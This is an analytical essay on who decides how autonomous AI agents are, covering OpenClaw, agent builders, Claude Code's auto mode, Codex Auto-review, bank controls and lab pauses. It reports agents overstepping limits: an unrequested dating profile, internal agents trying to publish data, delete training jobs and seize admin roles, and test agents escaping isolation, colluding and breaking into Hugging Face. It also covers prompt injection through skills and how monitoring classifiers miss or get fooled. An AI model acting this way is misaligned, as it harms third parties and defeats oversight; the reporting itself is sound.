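Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. He had derived it from Clawd, his own assistant, which he had named after Claude. By January he was calling the project Clawdbot. Anthropic's trademark complaint led him to rename it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 but had no effect on what the agent could do. Three days later he changed the name to OpenClaw because he didn't like how Moltbot sounded.

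Users give OpenClaw instructions through messaging services such as Signal, Telegram and Discord. It sends requests to a model the user chooses, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The user can change the model and keep the same accounts, files and permissions.

People extend OpenClaw with skills. A skill is a folder containing a text file that explains how to do a particular task, especially how to call the tools for it. Some skills come with the program, and users can download others or write their own. If two skills clash, the one in the user's workspace takes precedence. People who write downloadable skills therefore also shape what an agent does, and they may be strangers to the user, to Steinberger and to the company that trained the model.

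By 2 March 2026, after little more than three months, the project had 247,000 stars and 47,700 forks, more of each than AutoGPT's later totals. Freelancers and small businesses used it to research potential customers. In China, programmers adapted it to DeepSeek's models and local messaging apps, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared its security risk to a virus. By May, his company was testing a desktop product built on it.

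To be useful, OpenClaw needs wide access to things like a user's calendar, email and messages. This leaves it open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Security researchers at Cisco tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. They also criticised the skill repository for weak vetting. One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who didn't know how to use a command line. In March the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks.

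In another case, an agent caused harm without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had set up his agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents such as Moltbook, a social network. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening possible matches. He had not explicitly told it to do this, and he said the profile did not represent him authentically. The news agency AFP found another profile on the site that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent.

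Luo's case only partly fits the scaffolding view. He gave the agent a broad instruction and connected it to outside platforms, while the dating site's operators chose to accept profiles from agents. Evidently nothing in his setup made the agent ask before creating a profile. An approval step in the scaffolding would have prevented this, but more cautious training might have too, since signing somebody up for a dating site is the kind of ambiguous step where Anthropic trains Claude to pause.

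The people who maintain OpenClaw still choose its defaults. When Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, he announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. The foundation released version 2.0, with shared cloud sessions, on 30 August 2026. A reviewer for *The Register* noted that the sandbox for untrusted code was still off by default and that the program stored passwords and API keys unencrypted. Shared sessions also lacked firm boundaries around files and the network. NanoClaw, an alternative for businesses, runs its agents in isolated containers.

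### Better models in a similar loop

Richards, Nakajima and Steinberger started their projects without a frontier developer's permission. Their programs all pass a model's output to tools and return the results, but models had become much better at finishing the work by the time OpenClaw appeared.

AutoGPT with GPT-4 had averaged 5% on GAIA, while an agent using Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The two tests used different questions and scaffolding, so comparing them doesn't measure the model's contribution exactly. Still, the increase is probably too large for those differences to explain. OpenClaw's users in 2026 could choose models newer than Opus 4.

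People who favour developer control are right that developers affect how much autonomy users will find worth granting, even when developers have no say in the settings. AutoGPT's users could grant their agents full autonomy in 2023, but they got little for it until companies had trained better models. Yao and colleagues saw an early sign of how much training could help when they retrained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. The smallest then beat every prompting method on a version with nearly eight times as many parameters.

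They could also object that both waves depended on them. AutoGPT began as a program for OpenAI's models, and many of OpenClaw's users rely on Claude or GPT. OpenAI could have stopped most of the useful agents of AutoGPT's kind, at least for a while, by refusing their requests in April 2023. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn at the time that most of them depended on costly calls to OpenAI, though he expected that free models as capable as GPT-4 might one day replace it.

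By 2026 OpenClaw's users had such an alternative, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. The objection now holds mainly for tasks that only the best closed models can do.

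## The case that cloud platforms, employers and users decide

Most businesses that use agents will never write an agent loop or install OpenClaw. They buy agent software and configure it, so they seem to decide how autonomous their agents are. *Agentic AI needs an undo button*, an opinion article in The Business Times, assumes this when it proposes that enterprises give agents autonomy based on how well the enterprises can recover from the agents' actions.

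An agent can use only the accounts it can get credentials for. Customers usually supply those credentials, choose what starts the agent, and decide whether it waits for approval. They know things the developer doesn't, such as what a wrong refund would cost and how soon anyone would notice it. They can also revoke the agent's access to an account by changing the password, without asking the company that trained the model or the programmer who wrote the scaffolding.

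### Configuring an agent

An agent builder is a platform on which a business configures and runs agents with little or no programming. Microsoft's is Copilot Studio and Salesforce's is Agentforce. Amazon offers tools for building agents through its Bedrock service, where it also resells other companies' models.

Suppose the bookshop owner uses a builder instead of hiring a contractor. She probably works on a canvas, where she assembles the agent as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Staufer and colleagues found canvases in eight of the thirteen business platforms in their index, including Copilot Studio and Agentforce. She picks a model, if the builder gives her a choice. She adds connectors, which are ready-made links to other software, and signs in to the shop's mailbox and customer records so that the agent can use them. She sets a trigger, such as the arrival of an email, and chooses whether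 the agent must wait for her approval before it sends a reply. In a chain of shops, an administrator at head office might already have limited her options, for instance by blocking the connector to the payment system.

None of this changes the model. The connectors determine the agent's agency, meaning the range of actions it can take, while the trigger and the approval rule have the most influence on its autonomy.

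Staufer and colleagues place the design of such agents at levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale, because people configure the agents themselves or share the work with an AI assistant. Once deployed, the agents often run at levels 3 to 5. In six of the products, including Copilot Studio, Google's Gemini Enterprise and OpenAI's AgentKit, an event such as a new email or a database change can start an agent, which then carries out its task with nobody involved. The bookshop owner could be an operator while she draws the diagram and an observer once the agent is running.

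These levels describe what customers can do rather than what they usually do. Where a platform let customers build their own agents, the annotators rated the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, so their figures would not reflect a business that keeps an approval step on every action. The finding is good evidence that builders leave the choice to customers, but it doesn't show much about how customers choose.

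In HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined most closely, a customer makes an agent by filling in fields in a prompt that HubSpot has already written. By default the agent needs approval for its actions, but the customer can change that during set-up. Agents that start automatically can work in the background without any approval, which puts them at level 5. They mostly act on the company's own databases and customer records, so their mistakes are less likely to reach outsiders.

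Staufer and colleagues describe an agent of this kind as a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, with neither fully seeing or controlling what the other contributes. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves. HubSpot is certified for data security and privacy but leaves each agent's guardrails to the customer. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit also offer guardrails mostly as optional extras.

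Customers may not realise how much control they have given up. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent, and on some business platforms customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the agent from service. A customer who has chosen level 5 on such a platform has also lost the emergency off switch that Feng and colleagues leave to the observer.

### Buying the model from a cloud company

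A business that buys Claude directly from Anthropic has a contract with Anthropic. If it buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it deals mainly with Amazon, and Anthropic's usage policy binds it only if the terms it accepts there include that policy. Resellers normally pass such policies on. But Amazon then sends the bill and can suspend the account, so enforcement depends at least partly on how much effort Amazon puts into applying another company's rules.

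Monitoring depends on who runs the servers and who may read the requests. Amazon set up Bedrock so that the models' developers could not see customers' prompts or the models' replies. Under an arrangement like that, the reseller has to look for misuse itself. The developer learns only what the reseller reports, and may not know that the bookshop is a customer. The developer could still withdraw the model from the reseller, but every other business that buys it there would lose it too.

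A cloud company may be better placed than the developer to limit autonomy because it knows who the customer is. If the customer also builds and runs the agent on the cloud company's tools, that company's machines may hold the approval rule and the credentials as well as the model. The cloud company would then avoid one of the developer's main handicaps, which is being unable to tell whether a person approved a step. But it may not want to limit autonomy, since it earns money from the agent's computing as well as from the model.

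### How much autonomy users grant

The best evidence on what users do with their settings comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which drew on two sources. The first was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, made by many different customers' agents. Anthropic had to examine each call in isolation because it cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, where it could follow whole sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude did most of the classifying and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying records.

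New users of Claude Code, those with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run without approving any step in roughly 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

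The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. The figures cannot show whether these users are watching closely and rarely need to act, or are not watching at all.

The comparison between new and experienced users has another weakness. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Experience probably explains some of the rise, but such heavy users may also have been readier than most to trust an agent from the start.

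The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a doubling of the user base and to people returning from hobby projects to office work.

### The deployment overhang

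Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, users and products limit autonomy, and it could rise without better models.

The length of the longest turns grew smoothly across several model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release if ability alone were responsible. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than the longest turns.

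The METR comparison is weak, and Anthropic itself warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. A model may work much faster than a skilled person, so it could do five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. Few employers would leave an agent alone with a job it finishes only half the time.

The smooth curve is better evidence, but Latent Space notes that the longest turns recovered from their dip when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the model may matter more than the earlier trend suggested. People might intervene less because they trust Claude more or because a better Claude needs less help, and the figures from Anthropic's staff don't show which. Some overhang seems likely, but the study doesn't establish how large it is.

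On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Claude detected human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex.

Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. When its researchers checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always correct when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found human involvement when there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a customer's message that the agent is sorting, even though the customer isn't directing the agent. The estimate could also miss some human involvement, because a business may review an agent's output later, where Anthropic can't see it.

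The 73% is also a share of tool calls, not of agents. A coding agent that makes hundreds of file edits counts hundreds of times as much as an agent that sends one email, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls. So we can't tell from this figure how many small businesses let an agent answer their mail on its own.

Anthropic argues that a regulation requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene. The company sells autonomous agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, its separate finding that users approve nearly every prompt, including some dangerous ones, gives the argument some support.

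### Banks restrain their own agents

Large employers can go well beyond the settings a vendor offers. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (November 2026) described how several large and mid-sized American banks were managing agents they had developed themselves. All the major US banks use agents, in areas including payments, transactions and wealth management.

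The banks acted after an incident at OpenAI. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had tested the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. No bank had suffered such an incident, according to Reuters, but several set up teams to study whether they had similar weaknesses.

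The banks' restrictions cover most parts of an agent outside the model. Banks are giving agents fewer credentials, limiting which systems those credentials open, and separating agents from critical systems. One source said they also limit how long an agent can work and block its access to passwords and records. Banks are studying how to detect an agent that has started using a human employee's credentials. They are also reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created. Because disconnecting an agent could interrupt necessary work, they are testing backup procedures for functions such as loan processing and fraud detection.

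A limit on running time is one of the most direct controls on autonomy, and no model developer had to agree to it. This is probably the best example for the view that deployers decide. The evidence is limited because Reuters relied on unnamed sources, some details come from only one of them, and none of the banks published its rules.

The banks' response also exposes a weakness in the simpler versions of that view. One source told Reuters the episode showed that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. A customer can write a prompt telling the agent to ask first, but this works only if the model follows it. Withholding a password restrains the agent even if the model ignores instructions, provided it can't find another way in. Customers who want to be sure their decision holds therefore need controls outside the model, which take money and staff.

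### Websites and banks that turn agents away

Sometimes a user wants an agent to act on an outside service and the service's owner refuses. Amazon has gone furthest in testing whether such a refusal can be enforced, by suing Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, whose AI assistant can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity's executives at least five times not to access its store covertly with agents, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. Amazon alleged that Comet's assistant passed itself off as a person using Google's Chrome browser.

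In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on the assistant while the case continued. She found that the assistant probably broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, by entering accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) reports that the ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

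The appeal depended on whether an agent's actions are those of its user or its developer. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon argued that because those servers direct the assistant, its autonomous actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity argued that the assistant is software with no intent of its own and that the user is the one visiting Amazon.

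On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on the facts before the court, it was the user who had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

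The ruling strongly supports the case for user control because it attributes the agent's visit to the person who sent it. But it concerns only the meaning of "access" in the Act and its counterpart in California law. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. The answer might also be different if the agent ran on its maker's servers and contacted Amazon from there.

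MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider on 10 September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that a judge narrowed that complaint on 1 December but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Perplexity has defeated the temporary ban, but the courts have not settled the wider question of whether Amazon may keep such agents out.

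A website can block an agent without first winning in court. In September Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had just launched, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent had breached Amazon's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

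Amazon has to recognise an agent to block it. Browsers normally send a short label, called a user-agent string, that identifies the software, and Smith said Perplexity's decision not to label its assistant was central to the dispute. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the thirty agents they studied publish stable labels and network addresses that a website could check, while six use labels like Chrome's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they come from. An agent's developer therefore has some influence over whether a website can block it.

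JPMorgan Chase has taken a similar position to Amazon's. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced in October that the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026). An agent can still read some data, such as a balance, through an intermediary like Plaid that holds the customer's credentials. But it cannot send money or pay bills, and the bank has set no date for safeguards that would allow it to, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

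Security is a sensible reason for such a rule, but these companies also have money at stake. Bank shares came under pressure after Muse topped the download charts, because investors feared that agents would move customers' savings into accounts that pay more interest. JPMorgan is testing its own tool that moves customers' funds for a better return. Amazon sells agents too, and Perplexity says Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at advertisements. News publishers who backed Amazon in court openly cited this motive, telling the judges that advertisers pay for humans to see their ads.

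Blocking an agent is also different from setting its level of autonomy. JPMorgan's rule stops an outside agent from paying a bill even if its user would have approved the payment first. The rule limits what the agent can do at one bank, but the user can still let it run unsupervised everywhere else.

### Options and defaults from upstream

Critics can reply that customers choose only among the options other companies offer. HubSpot's software automatically selects the OpenAI model that a Breeze customer gets. The bookshop owner can require approval for each email only if her builder offers that setting, and how often she uses it depends partly on whether it is on by default.

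Anthropic's study contains evidence for this objection. Manual approval was still Claude Code's default during the study, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the difference between new and experienced users. If Anthropic repeated the study now that auto mode is the default, it would presumably find fewer sessions with manual approval, even though many users would not have chosen the mode themselves.

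Some of the restraint comes from the model. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops that Anthropic classified, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval or confirmation. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so it still pauses sometimes when a user has turned off every approval prompt. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomously an agent acts in practice.

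The objection applies less to a bank than to a small business. A bank can build its own agent, keep passwords away from it and cut it off after an hour, whatever options the vendor offers. The bookshop owner could in principle do much of this too, but she has a shop to run and no security team, so she will probably keep the builder's default approval rule.

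## The case that developers push autonomy rather than restrain it

When the bookshop owner keeps the default approval rule in an agent sold by a frontier developer, she accepts the developer's choice. The developer could use its control of the model to restrain agents, but it generally earns more when they work longer and stop less often. On this view, the chokepoint may well exist, but the companies that control it have a financial incentive not to use it.

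A motive doesn't prove that developers acted on it, so the argument depends on what they have done where they were free to choose, mainly in the default settings of their own products and with the agents they run themselves.

### What a long run earns

Developers charge API customers more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. Take illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a customer asks a chatbot a question with a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer, the developer takes in about one cent.

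The same customer then gives an agent a programming job that needs 100 calls to the model. The scaffolding resends the whole history with every call. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *g*, then *n* calls send *nP* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. With *P* = 10,000, *g* = 1,000 and *n* = 100, that is 5.95 million tokens, or $17.85. If the model writes 300 tokens at each step, the output adds 45 cents. The run brings in $18.30, roughly 1,700 times as much as the chat answer. Developers commonly discount text that repeats from one call to the next. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the run brings in about $2.50, still some 240 times as much as the chat answer.

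Suppose the agent stops at step 10 to ask for permission while its user is asleep. At the undiscounted prices, the developer will have earned 48 cents by morning instead of $18.30. The user may well approve the step then, so most of the money is only delayed, but an agent that waits for people completes fewer jobs in a week.

Real runs can be larger than this one. OpenAI has described a Codex run that lasted about 25 hours, used 13 million tokens and produced 45,000 lines of code.

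The example overstates the incentive. The developer has to pay for the computing behind the extra tokens, so only part of the added revenue is profit. Claude's subscribers also pay a fixed monthly price up to a usage limit, so an extra hour of work earns Anthropic nothing unless they reach the limit and buy a bigger plan. Yet Anthropic made auto mode the default for subscribers first, and stopped charging them for the extra tokens that auto mode's checks use. Billing by the token can't explain that decision, but competition for subscribers could, since an agent that finishes the job overnight is a better product than one that waits for approval.

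Revenue has grown while businesses have adopted agents. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and that most of it came through the API. A source told Reuters that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. These totals don't separate agents from chat, so they don't show how much of the growth came from autonomy.

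Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", though Quartz pointed out that he helps lead the gold rush he was describing.

### How auto mode replaces the approval prompt

Claude Code's auto mode is the clearest case of a developer changing how much autonomy its customers' agents have. On 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans began to start in this mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and its August announcement describe how a proposed action is handled:

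1. Rules that the user or the employer has written come first. They can forbid an action, allow it, or force the agent to ask. Auto mode ignores "allow" rules that are so broad they would let any program run, such as a rule permitting every Python command.
2. If no rule settles the matter, the classifier (by default Claude Sonnet 5) reviews the action, apart from some kinds that skip review. Besides overreach and actions prompted by hostile text, it blocks those that touch systems it doesn't recognise.
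3. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

The classifier should never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt relies on them. It therefore loosens a restraint that Anthropic trains into the model, as well as one in the software around it.

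Anthropic moved people who had never chosen a mode to auto mode, showing them a notice but requiring no action from them. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code shows those on subscription plans a one-time offer to switch. People who still approve commands by hand may see an extra option on the approval prompt that approves the command and turns on auto mode for the rest of the session. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law.

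On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on three of its plans. It said administrators of large organisations would get an email before the change reached them. Many of the apps' users don't write software. If the bookshop owner had first installed one of the apps in November and left the settings alone, she would probably have had an automated check on the agent's actions instead of being asked to approve each one.

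In one respect, auto mode gives Anthropic more control than manual approval, under which the user alone decides whether an action goes ahead. In many auto mode sessions, a classifier on Anthropic's servers reviews the actions, and Claude Code blocks an action if the server returns no verdict. Anthropic could tighten the classifier for all those sessions at once if it wanted agents to do less by themselves.

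### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic says it removed a safeguard that had mostly stopped working. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and many had found ways to avoid them. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and 43% of command-line users had written a rule that let Claude run nearly anything through a language such as Python. OpenAI noticed a "sizable minority" of its own staff doing the same with Codex.

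Even careful programmers seem to approve some agent actions with little scrutiny. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The answers are self-reported, but few people have a reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

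The main evidence is the study in which 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and allowed only 6 that testers had refused. Another 110 got past both. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, while auto mode did not.

Agents that stop less often do more, so they may also attempt more dangerous things. In the study, auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands, while people let through 86%. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as one reviewed by people for the same number to get through. Auto mode probably doesn't increase attempts that much.

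Anthropic had a product to justify, and the testers had no stake in the code. More importantly, the comparison is with people who had stopped paying attention, so it is weak evidence about a programmer who reads each command, or about a design that asks for approval so rarely that people take each request seriously. Anthropic's data suggests that such a design might work, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions.

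GitHub (2026) has built something closer to that design for its coding agent, Copilot. When a user selects "assisted" permissions, a language model lets clearly safe requests through and sends the rest to the user. In Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, the classifier can block a doubtful action and let Claude try another route, so the user may never hear about it. Anthropic didn't test auto mode against a design like GitHub's.

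Its other evidence is mixed. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed across Apollo's tests fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, which makes the improvement more credible.

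Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, 5.83% succeeded. This result is better evidence about the models than about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded on average even without permission checks, which left very little for the classifier to prevent.

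Auto mode is probably safer overall than the habits it replaced, but this doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because the safer setting was also the more attractive one. In businesses that had adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), according to Anthropic, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. The change therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if making agents safer meant making them slower.

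The change of default also affected users unequally. Switching to auto mode adds restraint for someone who had been skipping every check, but it removes a real check for someone who had been reading each prompt. The change mainly moved people who had never set a default, and they had been in Manual mode.

### Codex still asks, at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI sells a similar agent, Codex, and has a similar interest in long runs, but it has kept a different default. *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's guide to Codex as of June 2026, says that the agent normally runs in a sandbox with no network access. It can edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it needs the user's approval to work outside the folder or use the internet.

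In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex, which has a separate Codex agent, instead of the user, review each request to cross the sandbox boundary. The agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. When it refuses, it gives a reason, and in more than half of these cases the main agent finds an acceptable alternative.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Under the manual setting, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone to ask for approval. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found another way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

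They report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted, such as by sending data somewhere or weakening a security setting. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds. They also warn that testers tricked it into approving commands, and that it isn't reliable against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

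They object to approvals partly for commercial reasons. They argue that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission to fetch a web page. They present Auto-review as "a safer default", but customers still have to choose it. In September, *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide, recommended starting with requests for approval in most tasks. Users of the desktop app had to go into the settings before the other modes appeared in the menu.

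Two companies with much the same incentives chose different defaults, so the pressure to sell autonomy evidently leaves them some choice. But the defaults differ less than they seem to, because Codex limits what an agent can touch more than how long it can work alone. Claude Code originally asked before every file change, while Codex asks only at the boundary, which 93% of the actions in the illustration never reached.

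### Agents inside the laboratories

Much of the argument that deployers and scaffolding writers decide how autonomous agents are assumes that they are separate from the developer. Inside a frontier developer there is usually no such separation, because the same company trains the model, writes the scaffolding, hands out the credentials and decides whether a person has to approve any of the agent's actions.

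Both companies let their internal agents work with little approval. Auto mode is Anthropic's internal default, and staff told the programmer Simon Willison in the summer of 2026 that almost everybody there used it. At OpenAI, Auto-review accounted for most tokens used in the Codex desktop app by April. OpenAI combines Auto-review with tighter limits than many customers have. Its staff can't take Codex out of the sandbox, and the agent needs approval to reach an unfamiliar website.

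Three near misses at Anthropic illustrate how much access these agents can have. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to shut down processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. A third, asked for read-only access to billing, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic publicised the incidents because auto mode blocked all three, but Anthropic had also given the agents enough access to cause harm if they had not been blocked.

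Developers run agents internally mainly to speed up research, since they would only be paying themselves for the tokens. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI set a goal in autumn 2025 of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jakub Pachocki, who leads its research, later wrote that they didn't want to automate everything and expected AI to do a significant fraction of the research "in tandem with our own researchers". Even if AI does only part of the research, a company that tightly restricts its agents' autonomy risks falling behind one that doesn't.

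The worst known failure was the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which led American banks to tighten their controls. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its systems were responsible. In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

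OpenAI, rather than a customer or hobbyist, decided how many of these agents to run, what they could reach and which of its usual safeguards to switch off. It tried to contain them and failed. This seriously weakens the argument that developers should decide how autonomous agents are because they understand the risks best.

It is weaker evidence that commercial motives were to blame. OpenAI was measuring what its models could do in an attack, which a cautious developer also has to do before a release. Other developers had similar accidents in tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, which Google disclosed in September after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. An outside startup, Irregular, was testing Meta's model when a misconfiguration let the model reach the internet.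 These accidents seem to have come more from inadequate isolation than from any wish to give agents more autonomy.

### Pauses, delays and a dropped pledge

Developers have stopped several times in 2026, which is the best reply to the charge that they only push forward. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. According to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

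In September an internal OpenAI model got around safeguards to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models and, Business Standard reports, said the pause hurt its competitive position. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause also covered running the most capable models with tools. If so, OpenAI directly limited its own agents and gave up the benefit of using them. Later that month the company halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

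Anthropic's restraint first took the form of essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

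According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after the company listed them in an offering that raised a record $81 billion. One day's trading in a newly listed company doesn't prove much, but this kind of restraint could be good for business.

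Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presented the wait as a first step towards slowing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Given METR's findings on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work, even two weeks could be a significant sacrifice.

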